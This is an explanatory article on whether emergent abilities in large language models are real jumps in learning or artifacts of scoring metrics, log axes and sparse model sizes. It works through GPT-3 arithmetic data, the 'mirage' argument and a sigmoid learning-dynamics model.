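# Sudden abilities in language models: abrupt learning or an effect of the metric?

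## What a sudden ability is and how it is measured

Emergent abilities are skills that small language models lack and larger ones have, and that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers make these models bigger by adding parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and much of what the models do improves gradually as they grow. Some skills seem to improve abruptly instead, with models of several sizes failing at a task that the next size up can do. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether these jumps happen inside the models or come from the way people score the answers.

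Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that, on a graph of performance against model size, performance stays near random guessing up to some size and then rises well above that level.

One of their examples is arithmetic under few-shot prompting, where the tester puts a few solved problems in front of a new one and the model continues the text without any further training. On a mix of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until the version with 68 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has separate figures for three-digit addition, with 2,000 random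 problems per model:

| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.4 | 80.4 |

The smallest model gets three answers right, the one with 6.7 billion parameters gets 18, and the largest gets about 1,600. Wei and colleagues say the ability appears at 13 billion parameters, where the model still gets more than nine in ten sums wrong.

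The size at which this happens varies between models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores between 98.5% and 100% on its own set of simple additions for three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-3 still scored 1% at roughly that size. Wei and colleagues had expected such differences. They had already identified 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, and they suggested better training data as one possible reason.

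### Sharpness and unpredictability

Taken literally, the definition would include an ability that improved gradually over ten model sizes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the wording leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly intend both and do not count skills that improve gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, call the two properties sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness is a seemingly instantaneous change from absent to present, and unpredictability means that nobody could have foreseen the model size at which the change occurs.

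Sharpness and unpredictability don't have to go together. A sharp rise is predictable if some other quantity can be used to forecast it, and many scores are hard to predict without rising sharply. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). Scores on some of the other 28 rose suddenly, which they call breakthrough scaling. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. The 39% can also differ between studies. One of the tasks, a test of common-sense questions, behaved erratically in that study but followed a clean curve in another group's models.

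Forecasting methods have since improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that extrapolates accuracy from earlier measurements. Its mean error over 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a more conventional fitted curve. The mean error could still be this low if the network missed an occasional jump.

### From probabilities to a score

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. One sample question for GPT-3 is 556 plus 497, and the answer is 1053. A model that splits numbers into single digits has to produce four tokens to write that answer. Meta's LLaMA 3 models have multi-digit tokens such as "147" in their vocabulary, so they can write it in fewer.

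Before it writes a token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The per-token probability, p, is the probability it assigns to the correct token. For example, if the model has written 105, the correct next digit is 3, and the model gives 3 a probability of 0.8, then p is 0.8 for that token.

Cross-entropy loss carries the same information as p, the probability the model assigns to the correct token, but on a different scale. For a single token, the loss is −log p, using the natural logarithm, so p = exp(−loss). A p of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, a p of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a p of 1 gives a loss of 0.

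The pre-training loss, L, is the average of this quantity over the text a model trains on. Three tokens with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 3.0 would give an L of 1.3. In practice the average covers a huge mixture of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny fraction of it, so nobody can work out the p for 1053 from L. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than a particular day.

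L itself is remarkably well behaved. A scaling law is a formula for how it falls as developers add parameters, data or training time, and the simplest version for the number of parameters N is

L(N) = (c/N)^β

where c and β are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. If β were 0.1, a tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss by about a fifth, whether the model started at 100 million parameters or at 10 billion. Wei and colleagues cite curves of this kind that span more than seven orders of magnitude. Against that background, a row of near-zeros followed by 8% and 80% looks very odd.

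The figures in the table, however, are exact-match scores, not losses. Exact match gives an answer 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. The GPT-3 paper notes that the model often fails to carry a 1. If it misses the first carry in 556 plus 497, it writes 1043 and gets 0, the same as if it had written 7. Exact match is a very demanding standard for long answers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested a range of consumer models on addition, and most still made a noticeable share of errors once the numbers reached 20 digits.

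Token edit distance is more forgiving. It counts the token additions, deletions and changes needed to reach the correct answer, so if each digit is one token, 1043 is one edit away from 1053. But it is not necessarily more sensible, because it ignores the size of the numerical error. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that 2724 is also only one edit away from 9724, even though it is wrong by 7,000.

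Many tests use multiple-choice questions instead of free-form answers. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer from wrong to right. The Brier score uses the same probabilities but measures their squared distance from the true answer, so lower is better. In the two-option case, it can be calculated by squaring the gap between 1 and the correct option's probability, so the same change lowers the score only from 0.26 to 0.24. This small drop seems a fairer description of how much the model has improved.

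The Brier score and the loss are continuous, so a small change in the model's probabilities changes them only slightly. Multiple-choice accuracy on a single question can flip between 0 and 1 after such a change, so Schaeffer and colleagues call it discontinuous. They call exact match nonlinear because it responds to small changes in the model's probabilities, but very unevenly.

### Training steps, data and model size

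A jump also needs something to happen along, and there are three candidates for the horizontal axis.

A graph plotted against training steps follows one network. Each step adjusts the network's parameters slightly using a batch of text, and a jump means the same network failed at one point and succeeded soon afterwards. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how OpenAI's original GPT model became much better at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative at some point during its training. The blog post also describes grokking, in which a small network goes from chance to perfect accuracy on new algebra problems long after it has mastered the ones in its training set.

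The amount of training data usually grows with the number of steps, since each step uses more text. The number of steps no longer indicates the amount of data when a model trains on the same text repeatedly, or when researchers train separate models on collections of different sizes.

Model size is different because each point on that axis is a separate network with its own training run, and the line drawn between the points is a guess. The table has no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it cannot show where in that gap most of the increase happened.

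Most of the well-known examples of emergent abilities come from plotting performance against model size or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Wei and colleagues plot both and get similar curves, because compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters within most model families. They don't plot performance against the amount of training data, since many families train every size on the same amount. The relationship between compute and parameters is less consistent across families. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used about as much compute.

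Sudden learning during training and a sudden jump across model sizes require separate evidence. A network might learn a skill suddenly during training without any jump across sizes, because small and large models could all learn it before their training ends.

### What a logarithmic axis does

Graphs of emergent abilities nearly always put size or compute on a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase the same width. This can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a score rises by exactly one point per billion parameters, so that models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 1, 10 and 100. These points form a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis the curve rises 9 points between the first two models and 90 points over the same width between the next two. Better Programming's blog post *There are no "emergent abilities" in LLMs* criticizes the published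 graphs for this, with a similar toy example.

The choice of axis explains much of why the GPT-3 jump looks sudden. On a logarithmic axis from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the six models that score below 1% form a flat line across 55% of the width. On a linear axis, they fall within the first 4%, and the climb from 8% to 80% spreads over 93% of the width.

The bend remains on an ordinary axis, however. The score gains about 0.1 points per billion parameters up to 6.7 billion, 1.2 between 6.7 and 13 billion, and an average of 0.4 after that. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei redrew his own arithmetic graph on an ordinary axis and still found the spike between 7 and 13 billion. He also defends the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers scale models by multiplying their size, as with the PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. That seems right,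 so the logarithmic graphs aren't wrong, but readers should check the axis before judging sharpness by eye.

A logarithmic scale on the vertical axis can also make a sudden rise look gradual. Berti and colleagues object to one of the graphs in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper because, on such a scale, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. If the GPT-3 figures were plotted this way, the step from 8.4% to 80.4% would look about as tall as the step from 0.9% to 8.4%.

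### A jump in the model or in the score

Windows on Theory illustrates what is left to explain with an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jumps grows steadily, but a record of only whether she clears the hurdle will show repeated failures and then sudden success.

Researchers disagree about whether these jumps come from the metric or from how models learn. On the metric account, the probability p of getting each digit of a sum right rises steadily from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, and only the exact-match score computed from it jumps. On the dynamics account, p itself stays low for a long time and then rises sharply because the model learns the skill abruptly, so a continuous measure should show the jump too. The loss-threshold account holds that an ability stays at chance until the loss L falls below a particular value. Wei and colleagues had already warned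 that exact match could hide gradual gains, but the jumps they checked with partial-credit scores were still there.

If p rises steadily, developers can measure it on small models and may be able to predict when a larger one will pass a test. If p itself jumps, measurements on small models may not help them predict it, and Ganguli and colleagues worry that the abilities that surprise developers could be harmful.

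## The metric account: smooth gains per token scored as a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for the metric account at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and it is still the standard objection to emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, cites it as the reason people dispute that the abilities appear suddenly. A little earlier, the team behind BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had noticed that accuracy on a task could jump while the cross-entropy loss did not. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into a formula and tested its predictions.

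### From loss to exact match

Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls with the number of parameters N as (c/N)^β, like the scaling law for pre-training loss. Since p = exp(−loss), the per-token probability is

p = exp(−(c/N)^β)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If the answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself n times:

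exact match ≈ p^n = exp(−n(c/N)^β)

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument works for any smoothly falling loss. But they have to assume that the loss on sums falls smoothly, because scaling laws describe only the average loss over a whole body of text.

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Per-token probability p | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
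|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, p^10 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When a model's per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on ten-token answers, it makes three mistakes per answer on average instead of five, but its exact-match score rises by less than 3 percentage points. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake per answer but adds 55 points. Anyone who looked only at exact match would think that the model learned almost nothing at first and then suddenly learned the task.

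The bottom row is roughly the token edit distance, which falls in a straight line as p rises. The true edit distance is slightly higher, because models sometimes write too many or too few tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. A model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong for the same reason, and such clustering weakens the effect. In the extreme case, a model would get every digit right on 60% of sums and every digit wrong on the rest. Its average p and its exact-match score would both be 0.6, while the formula would give an exact-match score of 0.006 for ten digits.

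The formula also treats p as the chance that the model writes the correct token, which is true if the model samples each token from its probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable token, so a correct token with a p of 0.4 comes out every time if all the alternatives are below 0.4, and never if one of them is above it. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* and address it by replacing p with the share of positions where the model ranks the correct token first. Across 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of this share also fell as a power of model size, so the formula keeps its form under greedy decoding.

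### Small test sets and missing models

Schaeffer and colleagues name two other sources of apparent jumps, one of which is a test with too few questions. A model with a true score of 0.001 has a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90) and appearing on the graph as a zero. On 2,000 questions, that chance is only 14%. Small tests therefore make weak models look as if they have no ability, and long answers make this worse because they bring the models' true scores closer to zero.

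Resolution isn't the problem with GPT-3's three-digit additions, however, because even the smallest model got a few of them right.

The other source is too few large models. For example, GPT-3 has no version between its two largest, so researchers can only guess how performance rises from one to the other.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way to measure very low scores without writing more questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly until it got it right, up to 100,000 times, and estimated its success rate by dividing successes by attempts. They trained their own models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and could detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

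At this resolution, the small models were improving steadily. Hu and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. In Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that people often cite as emergent, the model has to name a film from a row of emojis. Their two ways of fitting the curve predicted 0.24% and 0.31%, and the model scored 0.26%.

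This is good evidence that models can improve steadily even while they all score zero. It covers only the low end of the curve, though, since even the largest model failed more than 90% of the time on both tasks. Luck also affects scores this low. Hu and colleagues had to remove films whose titles are ordinary words, because small models produced these by accident about as often as larger ones.

Critics of the metric account also object to changing the metric. They argue that a user who needs a correct sum cares about exact match, and that even if edit distance improves smoothly, this doesn't explain away a sudden rise in correct sums.

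### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

In their main experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues ran them with both greedy decoding and random sampling. They then scored the same answers in different ways, so any difference between the curves had to come from the scoring.

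Scores on answers of four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance. Each extra digit multiplied the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor and added a roughly constant amount to the edit distance, about as the formula predicts. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, all four models scored above chance on exact match, including those that had looked completely incapable.

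A weakness of this evidence is that it comes from only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the shape of the line between them is poor evidence for either gradual learning or a jump. The effect of answer length is more convincing because it appears among answers of different lengths from the same model, so it doesn't depend on this gap.

### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

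Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if an ability really emerges, a model family should jump on that task under every reasonable metric. To check this across BIG-Bench, they used an existing emergence score:

emergence score = ±(highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring models)

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. For GPT-3's three-digit additions, the results range over 80.25 points and the typical change between models adjacent in size is 0.25 points, so the score is 80.25 / 0.25 = 321. If eight models improved in equal steps, the score would be 7. The formula uses only the order of the model sizes, so it can't distinguish a sudden rise from a wide gap in size between two models.

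At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. A high score only suggests a jump, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. These appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them under just two, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. (Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) gives 25 of 29 metrics without jumps, a count from the earlier preprint.)

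The 92% is hard to interpret without a base rate. If about 92% of all BIG-Bench results used these two metrics, we would expect the same share of jumps under them even if the metric made no difference. BIG-Bench scores many tasks with several metrics, which helps, but comparing metrics on the same task gives much stronger evidence.

Schaeffer and colleagues used outputs from Google's LaMDA models that BIG-Bench had published. They took the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored the outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared, although other researchers dispute whether this holds more widely.

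They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will look like jumps through noise alone. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough to produce such false jumps.

### Creating jumps in vision models

If a metric can produce a jump, researchers should be able to create one where nobody had seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image models, for which they knew of no reported jumps.

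"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The paper then introduces a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For particular cutoffs, the networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

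In two further experiments with handwritten characters, networks of increasing size got steadily better at classifying single characters. But when a network had to classify every character in a group correctly to get any credit, the plot of score against network size looked like one published for an emergent ability.

These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump. They can't show that this happened in any particular language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it did. They write that their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models, but that some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. They also accept that a power law with a sudden break could explain other cases, and that the best metric depends on what people care about. In the Stanford HAI article, Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence that "we should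 be able to see it coming", a broader forecast than the experiments support.

### Longer answers shift the curve but don't steepen it

Schaeffer and colleagues present long answers as a cause of sharp rises. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only their formula, and it suggests that length alone can't do this. The exponent can be rewritten as

n(c/N)^β = (n^(1/β) · c/N)^β

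An answer of n tokens therefore follows the same curve as a one-token answer with a larger constant c. On a logarithmic axis, the curve shifts right by a factor of n^(1/β) and keeps its shape, so the climb is no steeper. If β is 0.5, a ten-token answer needs 100 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same score. Yue and colleagues write that longer sequences sharpen the transition, but their formula has the same form, so longer sequences only shift its curve.

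The steepness depends on β. For exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, n(c/N)^β has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 21.9. The number of parameters must then grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/β), whatever the length of the answer:

| Size exponent β | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in parameters from 10% to 90% | 25 trillion times | 480 times | 22 times | 10 times |

For the rise to occur within a tenfold increase in parameters, β must be about 1.34. Yue and colleagues measured exponents for average loss on six collections of text and code and, apart from one very poor fit, found values between 0.04 and 0.15. Even at 0.15, the same rise would take a nearly billionfold increase in parameters.

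The loss on a particular task can fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text. Ordinary text is never fully predictable, so part of its loss remains however large the model gets, and this flattens the measured curve. A sum has only one right answer, so its loss can keep falling towards zero. The success rates that Hu and colleagues publish for two programming problems imply that loss falls as a power of model size, with exponents of roughly 0.4 and 0.85, although their larger models also trained on more data, which adds to the effect of size. A steep rise on a graph therefore means either that loss on the task falls steeply or that too few models were tested to show the true slope.

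### What a few model sizes can do

A defender of the metric account can reply that the shift matters a great deal in practice. At the model sizes developers have built, accuracy on a short answer may already be halfway up the curve. A longer answer moves the flat start of the curve into that range, and with only a few models plotted, the rise that follows looks like a jump.

This works even with a moderate β. Take the four public GPT-3 sizes, set β to 0.5, and choose c so that the largest model has a p of 0.90. These are calculated values, not measurements:

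| Parameters | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer (%) | 10 | 31 | 59 | 90 |
| Five-token answer (%) | 0.001 | 0.3 | 7 | 60 |

Both rows come from the same p, but the top row looks like ordinary progress and the bottom row looks like an emergent ability. Most of the apparent jump falls in the 26-fold gap between the last two models.

More models should then reveal a smooth curve, and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) provides some evidence that they do. It covers 77 models from many families on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Performance on all four followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the weaker models' scores were enough to forecast those of the stronger models fairly accurately.

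That study still measured accuracy, so the extra models removed the apparent break without any change of metric. But its horizontal axis is a measure of general ability, calculated from the models' results on other benchmarks, rather than model size. Forecasts from training compute were considerably worse. The study therefore shows that these abilities can be predicted from other abilities, which is not quite the same as predicting them from size.

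The simple formula fits GPT-3's addition scores less well. Starting from the measured 8.4% at 13 billion parameters, with a β of 0.5, it predicts 3.2% at 6.7 billion and 51% at 175 billion, but the measured scores were 0.9% and 80.4%.

We can also calculate β from the scores, and the length of the answer cancels out. The implied β is about 0.08 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 0.94 between 6.7 and 175 billion, so no single power law fits both ranges. This could mean that the loss on addition starts to fall faster at around 7 billion parameters, as it would under the dynamics account. But there are more ordinary explanations. The few sums that small models get right may be the easy ones, and a model that gets the leading digits right and guesses the last two would already score about 1%.

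Hu and colleagues found similar behaviour with much finer measurements. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an odd pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Success rates on five of the tasks rose faster than a formula with a fixed β allows. The other three lacked data because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

The number of steps in a task can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula with its own β, the combined curve slows down compared with a single power law, because the easy steps improve first and the slowest step then limits success on the whole task. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one becomes dominant as models grow. They call their test of this idea superficial, and each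 task had only 20 questions. Still, their result is evidence against the simplest version of the metric account, because they measured success rates directly and the curves accelerated anyway.

### Thresholds on single questions and averages over many

Multiple-choice accuracy needs a different argument, because there is no long answer whose per-token probabilities must be multiplied together. Published scores are averages over many questions, so they need not jump even though the score on a single question flips from wrong to right.

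Suppose a test has 100 questions, and each flips from wrong to right at a different model size, with these sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic axis between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. The average score then rises steadily, by 50 points with every tenfold increase in size, even though every question has a threshold. The average jumps only if most of the questions flip at about the same size.

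Real questions within a task can differ widely in difficulty. Hu and colleagues compare two HumanEval problems. On the easier one, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 35% between their 0.03-billion and 0.2-billion-parameter models, and reached 80% at 1.5 billion. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion model succeeded only 0.8% of the time. If a task's questions are nearly identical, models might well start solving them all at once, but supporters of the metric account need to show that this happens in each task, because a discontinuous metric isn't enough by itself to produce a jump in the overall score.

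A smooth average can still be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. Before comparing the options, the evaluator rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has the whole remaining 0.6, it gets the question wrong.

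On a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% once the calculation included the wrong options, and converting the result to accuracy weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore the relationship, because that score also depends on the wrong options. These shifts do not cancel out over many questions, since moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the result on some questions and not on others. To forecast accuracy, a developer would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do this reliably.

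## The dynamics account: a skill's own parameters grow along a sigmoid

The metric account depends on the per-token probability p rising steadily as a model improves, but p doesn't have to rise that way. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple model in which a skill follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The skill stays close to zero for much of training, improves quickly and then levels off, even though the scoring has no threshold.

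The curve describes a single network during training. With extra assumptions, Nam and colleagues apply the same approach to larger datasets and larger models, and show that many such skills can add up to a smooth power law for the total loss.

### A puzzle with separate skills

Their test problem is multitask sparse parity, which Michaud and colleagues had introduced earlier. Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. The control bits specify the task, and the skill bits are random. Only a few of the skill bits are relevant to each task. The correct output is S if those few bits contain an even number of 1s and −S if they contain an odd number, where S is a fixed positive number.

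Suppose there are two tasks and six skill bits. Task 1 depends on the first, fourth and sixth bits, and task 2 on the second, third and fifth. If the skill bits are 101100 and the control bits select task 1, the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 0. They contain an even number of 1s, so the answer is S. If the control bits select task 2, the relevant bits are 0, 1 and 0. They contain an odd number of 1s, so the answer is −S.

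The network is trained only on the strings and the correct outputs, so it has to learn which bits are relevant. This is hard because a prediction based on even two of the three relevant bits is no better than a random guess. The third bit still decides whether the total is even or odd. With 32 skill bits, there are 4,960 possible sets of three.

The k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is the frequency exponent. With five tasks and an α of 0.6, the frequencies are about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5%.

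Nam and colleagues treat each skill as a separate function. The function for task 1 is +1 or −1 on inputs for task 1, depending on the parity, and 0 on all other inputs. Every input belongs to exactly one task, so only one function is nonzero on any given input.

The skill strength, R, is the average of the network's output times the correct parity, taken over inputs for that task. R is near 0 when the outputs are unrelated to the parity, and equals S when the network is perfect. If the output is always S or −S and has the correct sign on 75% of inputs, R is half of S. Like the Brier score, R is continuous.

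### Two parameters that have to grow together

The model has two parameters for each skill, a and b, and multiplies the skill's function by their product, R = a·b, which is the skill strength. The product corresponds to a two-layer network, where a signal passes through one weight and then another. The skill functions are already in the model, so training only adjusts a and b until R reaches S.

For a skill with frequency P, the contribution to the total squared error is

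loss = (P/2)·(S − ab)²

Gradient descent changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, at a speed proportional to the slope. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, then

da/dt = ηP·b·(S − ab)

db/dt = ηP·a·(S − ab)

How fast a changes depends on the size of b, and vice versa. If both are 0.03, each changes at only 3% of the speed it would have if the other were 1 and the error were the same. If both are zero, neither changes.

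By the product rule, the skill strength changes at the rate

dR/dt = b·da/dt + a·db/dt = ηP·(a² + b²)·(S − R)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, because their equations are mirror images. Then a² and b² are both equal to R, and

dR/dt = 2ηP·R·(S − R)

This equation has a simple solution. It implies that the logarithm of R/(S − R) rises at a constant rate of 2ηPS, so R/(S − R) grows exponentially. Rearranging for R gives the logistic function:

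R(t) = S / (1 + (S/R(0) − 1)·exp(−2ηPSt))

At first R is tiny, so growth is slow even though the error, S − R, is large. As a and b increase, each raises the other's gradient, and growth speeds up until R reaches half of S. After that, the shrinking error slows growth.

### How long the wait is, and how long the rise

The table compares the product model with one that has a single parameter w for the skill, so that R = w. The single parameter follows dw/dt = ηP·(S − w), and starting from zero gives R(t) = S·(1 − exp(−ηPt)). Both models use S = 1, the product model starts from R(0) = 0.001, and time is in units of 1/(2ηP).

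| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters, R = ab | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.994 |
| One parameter, R = w | 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

The one-parameter curve is steepest at the start and has no plateau, because the error is largest then and nothing else limits the speed. The product reaches its midpoint at time 6.9 (ln 999) and takes 4.4 units of time (2 ln 9) to climb from 10% to 90%. The climb takes nearly two-thirds as long as reaching the midpoint, so the curve is clearly S-shaped but far from a sudden jump.

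With S = 1, the one-parameter model also takes exactly 4.4 units of time to go from 10% to 90%. The second parameter therefore delays the rise here but doesn't make it faster.

A smaller starting value lengthens the wait and leaves the rise unchanged. Each tenfold reduction in R(0) adds 2.3 to the wait, so R(0) would have to be about 10^−19 before the rise took only a tenth as long as the wait. A more plausible way to get a sharper jump is to have more parameters that depend on each other. If the skill strength is a product of three equal factors and again starts at 0.001, the midpoint comes at 18.3 and the rise takes 4.0, about a fifth of the wait. (This three-factor example is a new calculation, using the same gradient rule.)

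A logarithmic time axis also makes the rise look sharper. The two-parameter curve climbs from 10% at time 4.7 to 90% at time 9.1, which is slightly less than one doubling of training time.

The jump also appears in squared error, which has no cutoff. In the two-parameter example, the skill's error is still 90% of its initial value at time 4 but falls to 10% by time 7.7. A supporter of the metric account therefore can't remove this jump by replacing a strict score with a lenient one.

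R grows even during the plateau. At the start it multiplies by about 2.7 in every unit of time, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. The later rise in this model is fairly sharp, but someone who could measure an R of 0.002 accurately could, in principle, forecast it well in advance.

### The starting values matter

The product model goes back to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studied linear networks with a hidden layer. In a linear network each layer only multiplies and adds, so several layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. Learning in such a network is still nonlinear, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

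Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes, each with its own strength. For suitable starting weights, each mode follows the same logistic equation as a skill in the later model by Nam and colleagues, and its learning time is inversely proportional to its strength. Stronger modes are therefore learned faster, just as more common skills are in the later model.

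Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. Its curves matched linear networks that started from small random weights reasonably well, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly on this task, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should study models of this kind before more complicated ones. They call the mutual effect of the layers the dynamical feedback principle, and use it to explain sudden abilities and several other phenomena in neural networks. *Position* is mainly a review, and its evidence on emergence is the 2024 experiment.

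It does explain an important condition, which is that both parameters have to start small. The difference C = a² − b² stays constant during training, and since (a² + b²)² = C² + 4R², the equation for any starting values is

dR/dt = ηP·√(C² + 4R²)·(S − R)

If C is zero, this is the earlier logistic equation. If C is much larger than R, the square root is almost constant, and the curve looks like that of the one-parameter model. For example, a = 1 and b = 0.001 give the same R(0) of 0.001 as two equal factors would, but R starts growing 500 times as fast and the plateau disappears. A layered structure alone therefore doesn't guarantee a sudden rise. Nam, Lee and colleagues note that developers often start networks with small weights, which favours the sigmoid.

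### Tests on real networks

Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on five parity tasks, each with three relevant bits out of 32. Every step used new random examples, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising them. They measured each skill's strength every 50 steps and repeated the experiment at least ten times.

A real network has to find the relevant bits, so it needs more time than the model. To allow for this, they multiplied the rate in the exponent by a constant, B². They fitted B² to a network that learned only one task, got 1/22, and used that value to predict all five skills in the larger experiment.

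The skills rose at about the predicted times. In the formula, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so with an α of 0.6 the second skill takes three times as long as the first and the fifth takes 13 times as long. Predicting four further skills with a constant from a single-task network is much stronger evidence than fitting a separate curve to each skill.

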